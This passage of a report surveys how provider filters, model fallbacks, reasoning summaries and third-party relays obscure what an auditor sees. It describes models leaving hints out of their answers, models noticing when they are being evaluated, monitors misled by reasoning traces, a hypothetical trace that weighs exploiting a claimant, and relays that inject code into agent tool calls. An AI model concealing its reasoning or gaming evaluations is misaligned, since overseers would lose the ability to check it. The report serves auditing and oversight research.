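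The labels in a log can be wrong too. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 14 phrases. One of the model's three supposed refusals of harmless questions was actually an answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. A researcher also read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found six safe. Six of the 13 answers that the output check blocked were also safe.

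### Anthropic's refusal and fallback record

Customers rarely see a provider's internal logs, but some providers report interventions in the response. In the Claude API, these reports amount to a short log of the filter's actions, in a format that Anthropic publishes.

| Field | What it contains | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason (`stop_reason`) | "refusal" if a classifier declined the request | A filter caused the refusal |
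| Category (`stop_details.category`) | One of five policy areas, or nothing | Which kind of rule applied |
| Serving model (`model`) | The model that produced the returned message | Whether the requested model answered |
| Fallback block (`fallback`) | The model that declined, the model that took over, and the reason | Where one model's text ends and the other's begins |
| Usage by attempt (`usage.iterations`) | The models that ran and the tokens each one read and wrote | How much text the customer never received |

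The stop reason is the most reliable field for counting blocks. The category and explanation can both be empty, and Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording may change. A refusal arrives as an ordinary response, so monitoring software that counts only errors will miss it.

The five categories cover cyberattacks, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. An auditor can trigger the reasoning category by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in full. Anthropic charges customers for refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, even when the refusal comes before any output, because it measures few false positives there. This is a rare public hint about how many blocks are justified, but the company gives no figures, and a small number of mistakes can still be a large share of a small number of blocks.

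A streamed answer opens with the name of the requested model. If the classifier stops that model partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so the opening name is wrong for the rest of the answer. The fallback block separates the two models' output, and an auditor should score each part separately.

Later turns in a conversation are easier to misread. After a fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model answered, and they usually send the next turns straight to it. Those turns contain no fallback block, because no model declined them. An auditor can recognise these turns by the name of the serving model and by a usage record that lists an attempt by the fallback model and none by the requested one.

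Suppose the classifier stops Claude Fable 5 in the second turn of a ten-turn conversation, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers from then on. An auditor who counts fallback blocks will find one affected answer, but there are nine. The auditor should also leave out turns three to ten when estimating Fable 5's raw rate, because Fable 5 never received them.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically pass a flagged request to an Opus model and tell the user, while the API returns a refusal unless the developer has asked for a fallback. The same prompt can therefore produce a full answer in the apps and an empty response through the API.

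Visible fallbacks also let outsiders notice when a filter changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August 2026 it retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. An auditor who had counted fallbacks before and after the retraining could have checked that figure, even though the model's name stayed the same.

### What Microsoft and Amazon return

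The large cloud platforms, which host many companies' models, also report blocks. If the filter on Microsoft's Azure service stops a prompt, Microsoft tells the customer in an error message that the prompt triggered the filter. If it stops an answer, Microsoft marks the response with a finish reason of "content_filter". Responses can also list the filter's findings by category, with a severity rating and whether the filter removed anything. Microsoft's example shows these findings for an answer that passed, with every harm rated "safe", so an auditor can see how the filter scored answers it let through.

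These fields can show whether the filter or the model is behind a common complaint, refusals that persist after users loosen the filters. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, described refusals of requests about medical appointments and job listings, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their least strict level. An apology in ordinary text with no filter mark would suggest that the model wrote the refusal, in which case loosening the filters further would not help.

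Amazon's platform offers a more detailed record called the trace, which AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists as an optional setting. The trace can include assessments of the input and the output and a reason for the filter's action. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* lists a field for the model's own output. If that field keeps the wording from before the filter masked or blocked it, the customer has both *y* and *z* and can compare them. With the trace off, the customer has to rely on the response. According to a personal blog post, Barking Iguana's *Guardrails, Watermarks, and Refusals*, the response to a block includes a stop reason showing that a guardrail intervened.

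An auditor often reaches these platforms through another company's software, which may pass on only part of the record. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the business software company Infor, gives an example of a blocked request. The reply shows whether the filter flagged the input or the output and gives violence as the cause. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, although the token counts are all zero. An auditor who sorted replies by model name would count this notice as one of Claude's answers.

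### The silent limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a safeguard against its use in developing advanced language models, for instance by building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. When a request seemed to have this aim, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 319-page system card, which sets out the model's safety tests, disclosed the safeguard in one paragraph. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces it.

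The card listed three methods Anthropic could use: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or retraining a small part of the model. The first changes the effective request *q′*, and the other two change the model *M*. None of them changes the answer after the model produces it, so even an auditor with Anthropic's copy of the raw output would have found it identical to the delivered output.

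Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) credits the news to Maxwell Zeff of Wired. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did, and the API would give a reason for the refusal. By June 11 Anthropic had rewritten the passage in the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

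Anthropic also explained, in a statement that Willison reproduces, why it had made the safeguard invisible. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to be robust before release, which takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, with very few false positives, and Anthropic could release the model sooner.

The argument has some force against a casual rival, but a skilled one could still run the code that Fable 5 wrote, or put the same question to another model and compare the answers. Rivals could also learn from the system card that the safeguard existed and which topics it covered. Anthropic was already using visible safeguards for biology and cyberattacks, where it feared serious harm, so it evidently did not think a safeguard had to be hidden to work.

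The argument conflicts with auditing, because auditors learn about a system by probing it. The notice that helps a rival find a wording that passes also lets a researcher count interventions. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% estimate or the claim of few false positives. Random testing would have been little use, because at a rate of 0.03% an auditor who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a one in four chance of triggering the safeguard even once, and would not have recognised it.

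Safety researchers want to know how much a model can speed up AI development. Anyone who tested the public Fable 5 for this would have measured the weakened version and reported that the model was less capable than it was.

Making the safeguard visible had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, which would send more people doing ordinary machine learning to a weaker model. Those users would know they had been rerouted, and could rephrase the request or use another company's model. Under the original policy, a researcher flagged by mistake might have spent days following bad advice. A company that wanted to hide a safeguard from users could give auditors a separate record of when the safeguard was triggered, but Anthropic announced no such arrangement here.

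### ChatGPT's safety routing

Nine months earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had begun testing a system that sent some ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder reported that users received no notice when a switch happened, so this was a silent intervention, even though OpenAI had announced the system in general terms.

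Asking ChatGPT afterwards which model wrote an answer is a poor substitute for a mark on the answer, because the router may send the question to a different model. According to The Decoder, users also found that questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness could trigger a switch, so asking might change what the auditor is trying to observe.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au), a user compared pairs of prompts to work out what triggered the router. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. The analysis attributes this to the praise and the pet name. That is plausible, but a single pair can't rule out chance or the influence of earlier messages.

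In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* described sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said it would instead use GPT-5 Instant, which responds faster, for users who had chosen the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. A researcher who tested the same messages before and after that change could have been comparing two models without knowing it.

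Those accounts are now more than a year old and may not describe ChatGPT's current routing. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates that look for signs of risk building up over time. If the safeguards now depend on how a conversation develops, an auditor who sends single messages may never trigger them.

Even a visible label may be unreliable. In August 2026, users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), that a smaller model was answering them while the label on each message still showed the one they had selected. A reply promised that a team would look into it, but the complaints are unconfirmed. If the users were right, an auditor who relied on the label would have reported the wrong model.

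## Summaries shown in place of the model's reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google never return a model's reasoning trace through their APIs and offer at most a summary of it. Summarising therefore affects every request on which a model reasons, whereas filters change a small share of answers.

Suppose the insurer's model drafts a letter refusing part of the farmer's claim, and the claims clerk wants to know why. The clerk may have a summary of the model's reasoning trace, which can omit or distort parts of the trace. The trace can in turn omit or distort parts of the computation that produced the letter. An auditor with the raw trace could check the summary against it, but would still not know whether the trace accurately described the computation.

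### What Anthropic's customers receive

When a Claude model reasons before answering, the API returns "thinking" blocks ahead of the answer. Each block has a field for readable text and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The encrypted copy lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning in the next message.

Anthropic lets customers choose what goes into the readable field through a setting called `display`:

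- "summarized" returns a summary.
- "omitted" returns an empty field.
- "updates", still on trial, returns only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

The setting for displaying reasoning defaults to "omitted" on 14 models, including every Claude 5 model, so an auditor who doesn't change it will find the reasoning field empty. Anthropic says its summaries keep the key ideas of the reasoning, but customers have nothing to compare them with.

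With "summarized" switched on, progress notes that the model wrote for the user look the same as summaries of its reasoning, so an auditor looking for the model's private plans might be reading these notes instead. Anthropic also replaces some reasoning, for safety, with marked blocks that contain no readable text. An auditor can count these blocks but can't learn what reasoning was removed.

A fallback can also cut a model off from earlier reasoning. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the encrypted traces that those two models produce, so if a filter passes a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, Opus continues without Fable's reasoning. If the insurer's letter changed direction at that point, the missing reasoning might be the cause.

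Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning trace, whether or not the customer receives a summary, so the number of output tokens billed doesn't match the text in the response.

### OpenAI and Google

The other two companies have similar rules. Google's page covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Not returned | Not returned | Not returned |
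| Summary | Off by default on newer models | Only on request | Only on request |
| Encrypted reasoning | In each thinking block | By default when OpenAI does not store the response | Yes, as "thought signatures" |
| Charge | Full trace | Full trace | Full trace |

OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can see summaries from the latest models. Google says it charges for the full thoughts because the model has to generate them before summarising them. Both companies report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

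A summary can be empty even when the model reasoned. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that this may happen because of the customer's settings, too little reasoning, or image content. Faults can also cause it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that one summary setting had begun returning nothing on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, while the other settings still worked. An auditor using that setting could have concluded that the models had stopped reasoning.

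*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights but scored only their final answers. It did not score the summaries of the models' reasoning, which it described as often empty and at most a "compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of that reasoning.

### What an auditor loses

Imagine that the trace behind the insurer's letter ran as follows:

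1. The policy excludes pollution.
2. The exclusion may not cover a spill on a neighbour's land.
3. The farmer seems unlikely to appeal, so the letter could refuse everything.
4. That would be unfair, so the letter should offer partial payment.

The summary might read "Reviewed the pollution exclusion and decided to offer partial payment." This is accurate but omits the third step. A regulator would want to know that the model had considered exploiting the farmer, even though it abandoned the plan, because the model might go through with it next time.

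The summary also leaves out the order of the model's reasoning. If the model had settled on a sum first and looked for reasons afterwards, the same sentence would still fit. Because the summary skips steps, the auditor can't find where the argument went wrong.

Customers can't check the bill either. Suppose the insurer pays for 8,000 reasoning tokens and receives a 200-word summary. It has no record that shows whether the model wrote 8,000 tokens or 5,000. Repeating the request would reveal a sudden change in the count but not whether the usual count is accurate. With OpenAI's models, a customer can pay for reasoning and receive no answer if the reasoning uses up the length limit.

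*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared displayed summaries with hidden traces and found that the summaries were far shorter and sometimes misrepresented the reasoning.

### What answers leave out

Without a summary, an auditor has only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning trace appears in its answer, using 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose traces are visible. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each paired with misleading hints such as a professor's opinion or leaked information. In about 35,000 responses, they chose the wrong answer the hint suggested 10,506 times. Young then searched each trace and answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

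| Where the hint words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

An auditor who read only the answers would have found the hint mentioned in 33% of these cases, compared with 88% for an auditor who also read the traces.

How often hint words appeared only in the trace varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used them in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B used them only in the trace in just 19.6% of cases. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models often cited the professor openly, but in 62.7% of the cases involving leaked or unauthorised information, the hint words appeared only in the trace.

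Searching for words misses paraphrases. Words on Young's list such as "source" and "pattern" could also turn up by chance in a trace thousands of tokens long, so the 55.4% may be too high. Young did not test summaries, so the study can't show how many of these mentions a summary would keep.

For *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tested its own models with 13 evaluations in which a second model, the monitor, tried to detect things such as cheating, bias or the use of a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Detection of flattery was weak, and very low in one test.

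OpenAI also tried asking the model afterwards whether it had done anything wrong. This helped, but less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning trace behind it. Questioning a model is therefore a poor replacement for reading its reasoning. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on OpenAI's closed models, and the comparison doesn't show how well a monitor would do with summaries either.

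A more recent test suggests the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had GPT-6.2 Astra monitor GPT-6 Astra for violations in a simulation. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full trace. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation. One plausible explanation is that the trace contained a convincing excuse. AISI has also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

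### What the trace itself leaves out

Even an auditor with full access to a model's reasoning traces would not see all of its computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter. The correction doesn't appear in the trace, so the model must have made it in calculations that it never wrote down.

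The same gap appears in tests that give models hints. Exame describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Young found hint words in far more traces, 88%, but the studies used different models and different tests of what counts as a mention.

An explanation can omit a hint without being false. Exame cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful under other measures.

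*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports over 9,000 tests on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned hints in the questions unprompted, but admitted noticing them when asked. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them. The admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model asked about a hint may find it by rereading the question. When ordered to report hints, the models did, but they also reported hints that did not exist, and their accuracy fell.

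The gap may be widening. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, puts GPT-6 Astra's limit at problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The more a model can do without writing, the less of its reasoning even a complete trace has to show. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

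### The dispute over withholding traces

Providers want to stop rivals from copying their models. A reasoning trace shows how a model reached an answer, which makes it better training material than the answer alone. OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to a less capable model or a different organisation, and describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

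The best reply is that evaluators differ from customers because they need a limited number of traces and can accept a contract that forbids training on them, as the evaluation group METR has done for some models. Providers can answer that a contract only lets them penalize a leak after it happens. Large evaluations also use other models to read the traces, and sending OpenAI's traces to a competitor's model would give the competitor the material OpenAI wants to protect.

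According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Running an open-weight monitor on the evaluator's own computers would keep the traces away from competitors and avoid the shared blind spots. But it might be a worse monitor, since OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors.

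The other published reason is to prevent misuse. Anthropic says that summaries do this, and OpenAI has said that it shows only summaries "for safety", though neither gives details in those documents. A model might, for example, work through how to make a poison before deciding to refuse, and a raw trace would give the user the method anyway. This is a good reason to keep traces from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from evaluators who test for dangerous knowledge, because they already handle such material and need to know whether the model has it.

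Showing traces to everyone could also make them less useful. OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where training does not punish the model for what it writes. If customers could read every trace, a company would have a commercial reason to train its models to make their traces more presentable, and a monitor would learn less from them. Limited access for evaluators creates much less of this pressure.

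AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three jobs for which evaluators want traces: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. In each job, the trace can help show whether an error was deliberate. If the insurer's model files the wrong claim number, the tool call alone can't show whether the model misread the letter or changed the number on purpose.

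Traces can also show that a test was unrealistic. Exame reports on an OpenAI study of six models that sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. An auditor who couldn't see the trace might assume that a model that behaved well in such a test would behave the same way with ordinary users.

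Providers' strongest argument against giving evaluators access to traces is that traces are unreliable, are becoming less informative and can even mislead a monitor, so evaluators would gain less than they expect. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring traces lets some misbehaviour through and may not remain possible, yet recommend using it alongside other methods. The test in which the trace made the monitor worse supports their advice. An evaluator could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and the trace, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. Together they would miss at most the 19% that the actions-only monitor missed, but would raise more false alarms.

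The providers' reasons justify showing summaries to ordinary customers, but they are much less convincing as reasons to withhold the full reasoning from a few evaluators who work under contract. The encrypted copies of the reasoning offer a possible compromise. An auditor could keep the copies from a test and ask the provider to decrypt selected ones after an incident, though the auditor would still have to trust the provider to decrypt them honestly.

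### Checking a model's identity through its summaries

Summaries could also be used to detect model substitution, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. Their system, SumMark, hides a statistical mark in each summary, whereas other tests check a model's ordinary answers for characteristic patterns.

An auditor whom both sides trust first enrols each model the provider offers. The auditor uses a secret key to choose a different list of tokens for each model, covering about 30% of the model's vocabulary. The auditor then trains an adapter, a small add-on that makes the model favour the listed tokens when it writes summaries. The provider has to switch on the right adapter whenever it writes a summary under that model's name.

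To check a summary, the auditor counts the listed tokens, *C*, and compares the count with genuine summaries of the same length, which have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

*Z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 110 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 70 would score (70 − 110) / 8 = −5, so the auditor would suspect a substitute. The auditor needs only the summary, the model's advertised name and the key, not the provider's logs.

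Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models, three Qwen and one Llama, swapping them in seven combinations. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, SumMark detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on coding questions. The lowest detection rate for any combination was 87.4%, on general questions. Ordinary text classifiers, which looked for differences in style rather than a hidden mark, did much worse. The best detected 86.8% of substitutions on mathematics questions. The answers themselves carry no mark, and their quality changed little.

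Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly weakened detection. Translating the summary into another language and back cut average detection to 79%, and to 57.4% for the worst combination. A provider can also try to fake the mark by training its own adapter on genuine summaries, and in the worst case 62.9% of the fakes passed. The test was also poor at detecting when a provider served a compressed version of the smallest Qwen model. On coding questions, it caught 3.6% of cases with the milder of two kinds of compression.

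The provider must cooperate when the scheme is set up and on every request. Training an adapter requires working access to the model, which companies with closed models may be unwilling to give an outsider. A relay that secretly substitutes another model has no reason to join the scheme, but if the original provider took part, customers could notice that the relay's summaries lacked the mark.

Even a perfect score would not prove which model wrote the answer because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a provider can use one model for the answer and another for the summary. A cheap model could write the insurer's letter while the advertised model wrote a correctly marked summary. Anthropic already uses separate models for reasoning and summarising, so the scheme would identify its summariser unless Anthropic changed that arrangement.

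A failed check is ambiguous too, because an honest provider could fail if the insurer's gateway translated the summaries. Where the summary is empty, as it is by default on the newest Claude models, there is nothing to check. The mark also does not show that a summary is accurate, since the right model can write a misleading account of the reasoning and still use the right words.

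## Gateways and relays run by third parties

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document at least part of what their filters and summarisers do. Many people who resell access to those companies' models document nothing, and some don't give their names. Most of what outsiders know about relays therefore comes from researchers who opened accounts, sent test requests and checked what came back.

### Who runs them and why people use them

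A developer who wants models from three providers normally needs three accounts, three bills and three versions of the connecting code. An intermediary offers all the models through one connection and one bill, sometimes at a lower price, as Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. Other customers can't connect to a provider directly, because OpenAI's API, for example, is not available in China, Russia or Iran.

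A company that runs its own gateway, like the farm insurer, decides what the gateway does, and an auditor it hires can read the settings and logs. A commercial relay, such as OpenRouter, openly sells access to many providers' models. An unofficial reseller sells access without the provider's permission, often in countries where the provider does not sell. An auditor can't always tell these operators apart by their software. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that resellers mostly run one-api and new-api, two open-source programs that also have legitimate uses.

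*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China can buy Claude tokens from unofficial resellers for as little as 10% of the usual price. According to Willison, some of the supply comes from free trials and stolen credit cards. The free versions of chatbots and coding assistants are another source. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn such access into an API, 93% of them created in 2026. On half of the 1,588 routes they traced, the software rebuilt the prompt or the conversation history, so the model may not have received exactly what the customer sent. A customer who pays for a developer API may also be getting a consumer chatbot's answers.

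### The March 2026 audit of shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, relays that offer indirect access to a provider's models in regions the provider restricts. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. The code for 92 of them called a language model through an API, and 21 of those 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the same web addresses and followed up any new ones until they found no more. By December 2025 they had found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Fifteen of the services belonged to individuals whose identity nobody could verify.

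The researchers audited three relays, which they call A, E and H. They chose these for their popularity, public access and range of models, so they are not a random sample. Between September and December 2025, they sent the same questions, three times each, to every relay and to the official APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They tested eight models on science and mathematics, and three of the eight on medicine and law.

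| Relay | Average accuracy below the official API, science and mathematics | Average accuracy below the official API, medicine and law | Models that failed the identity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 points | 17.0 points | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.6 points | 15.7 points | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.5 points | 14.8 points | 4 of 8 |

Some gaps were much larger than the averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the medical questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three relays. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through relay A than through Google's API.

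To test safety, the researchers sent harmful requests disguised by four published methods, and a second model rated how harmful each answer was. With one of these methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash's harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google's API and about 0.67 through the relays. An auditor using a relay would have reported that the model was safer than it was. GPT-5 mini sometimes scored higher through a relay, but relay A's score of 0.04 was only slightly above the official 0.02.

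The identity test compared each model's answers to set questions with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 best matched a different model from the one advertised. The model advertised as GPT-5 on relays A and E best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the researchers tried the test on systems they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time. But four of the 11 mismatches were with a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A relay operator trying to save money would have little reason to do this, so some of these results may be errors.

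Zhang and colleagues say that they cannot identify how a substituted model was made, and that passing their tests does not prove a relay is genuine. Their results also cover only a few months. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time they wrote the paper.

### The April 2026 study of 428 relays

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) looked for deliberate tampering. The researchers bought access to 28 relays from the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes the procedure from the full paper. The researchers ran a coding agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks by calling tools, through each relay. They executed every returned tool call in an isolated system and recorded what it did. They also let the relays see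 planted credentials, such as a working key to an Amazon cloud account, and watched for anyone using them.

This study judged relays by what the returned commands did, not by how closely the answers resembled official ones. It counted a relay as injecting code only if the relay had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

| | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
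|---|---|---|
| Injected code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Planted Amazon credential used afterwards | 0 | 17 |
| Planted cryptocurrency key drained | 0 | 1 |

Paid relays are not clearly safer than free ones. The rate was 3.6% for paid relays (one of 28) and 2% for free relays (eight of 400). Even if the 28 had been a random sample, a single case would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to about 18%.

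The count of 17 covers only credentials that someone later used, so a relay that copied a credential without anyone using it would have looked honest. Two of the nine injecting relays tampered only under certain conditions, so a shorter test might have missed them, and Liu and colleagues warn that other relays may have had conditions their tests never met. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source programs accounted for most of the free relays. The study excluded relays for large companies and invitation-only services, so its rates do not apply to them.

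### The November 2026 study of 20 relays

Wu and colleagues tested whether relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 delivered what they advertised. They found candidates by asking four chatbots for recommendations and by searching community lists and the web. A service qualified if it had an English interface, took credit cards or PayPal and asked for a deposit of no more than $15. They sent all requests from the United States. Of the 20 relays, ten charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

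For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API, then flagged the relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would readily explain. They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later with new answers from the official API.

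In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result suggests but does not establish a link with price. The researchers had also enlarged the sample after seeing early results from cheap relays, which weakens the comparison. In the March audit, price did not predict how much accuracy a relay lost.

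The test flagged six relays in both rounds. Three relays lost their flag in the second round, and two gained one. One of the newly flagged relays charged the official price and had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second round, it scored 25 points lower. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Part of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

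Relays that the test did not flag may still have been substituting models. In a simulation, a relay replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, and the test missed the change 96% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether relays obeyed an instruction not to call tools. Their requests to Claude Opus 5 listed a tool that did nothing and set the option that forbids the model to call any tool. Four relays returned calls to the tool anyway, 30 in all, and 24 of these came from one relay that the study labels R11. A fifth relay returned two web-search calls to GPT-6 Astra requests that listed no tools. The official APIs returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round.

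A relay might have added these calls, the model might have failed to follow the setting, or software that converts between formats might have dropped it. Hou and colleagues found 210 routes on which such software turned ordinary generated text into tool calls. It might produce a call regardless of the user's setting, though nobody has shown that these relays used it. A program that relies on the setting could run an action the user had forbidden, so the program itself should reject any call the user has not allowed. An auditor who used one of these relays to test whether Claude follows the setting might attribute the relay's error to the model.

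The same study found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to requests for code and set-up instructions.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Nine of 428 relays failed in April and nine of 20 in November, but the two figures count different things.

| | Zhang and colleagues, March | Liu and colleagues, April | Wu and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays tested | 3 popular with researchers | 428, mostly from Chinese-language sources | 20 with English interfaces and card payment |
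| Compared with | Official APIs | What the returned commands did | Official APIs, in both rounds |
| Main count | 11 of 24 relay and model combinations matched another model | 9 of 428 relays injected code | 9 of 20 relays differed in accuracy in the first round |

The two searches for injected code found it at nine relays in April and at none in November, but their methods differed too much to combine the results into a single rate (nine of 448 relays, or 2%). The April researchers gave a working agent tools and credentials and ran whatever came back. The November researchers sent single, harmless requests and ran nothing. A relay that tampers only with agents' sessions could pass the November test and fail the April one. Wu and colleagues therefore regard their result as compatible with the attacks found in other settings and decline to pool the rates.

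No study sampled relays at random from the whole market, so none can estimate what share of all relays misbehave. Each found misbehavior among relays of a certain kind and reports its rate in that sample.

### Why a different answer does not prove a different model

A relay's answer may differ from the official one because the relay used a different model, changed the request, or edited the answer before returning it.

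In the March audit, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nearly 47 points on medical questions through all three relays, yet it passed the identity test on all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Conversely, where the identity test matched GPT-5 to a small open model, its mathematics score fell by only 2 to 8 points, much less than one would expect from such a swap.

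Instructions alone can have a large effect. While developing their questions, Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 got 20 of 40 right, but only 6 when told to decline any it couldn't answer. In the second round, one relay's Claude refused harmless questions in 29 of 135 answers, while the official version did so once. When the researchers left out the refusals, the difference from the official model disappeared. A filter or an added instruction would explain this better than a weaker model would.

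Another relay, which charged the official price, seemed to add a coding assistant's instructions to each request. That could explain why its Claude Opus 5 answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 97% for the official version.

### A correct bill for an unexplained number of tokens

Wu and colleagues also compared the input token counts that each relay reported for the same request. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while relay R11 reported 4,418 and listed 4,224 of them as cached. Cached tokens are input that the provider has processed before and charges for at a lower rate.

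R11 charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. Its charge for the input was therefore

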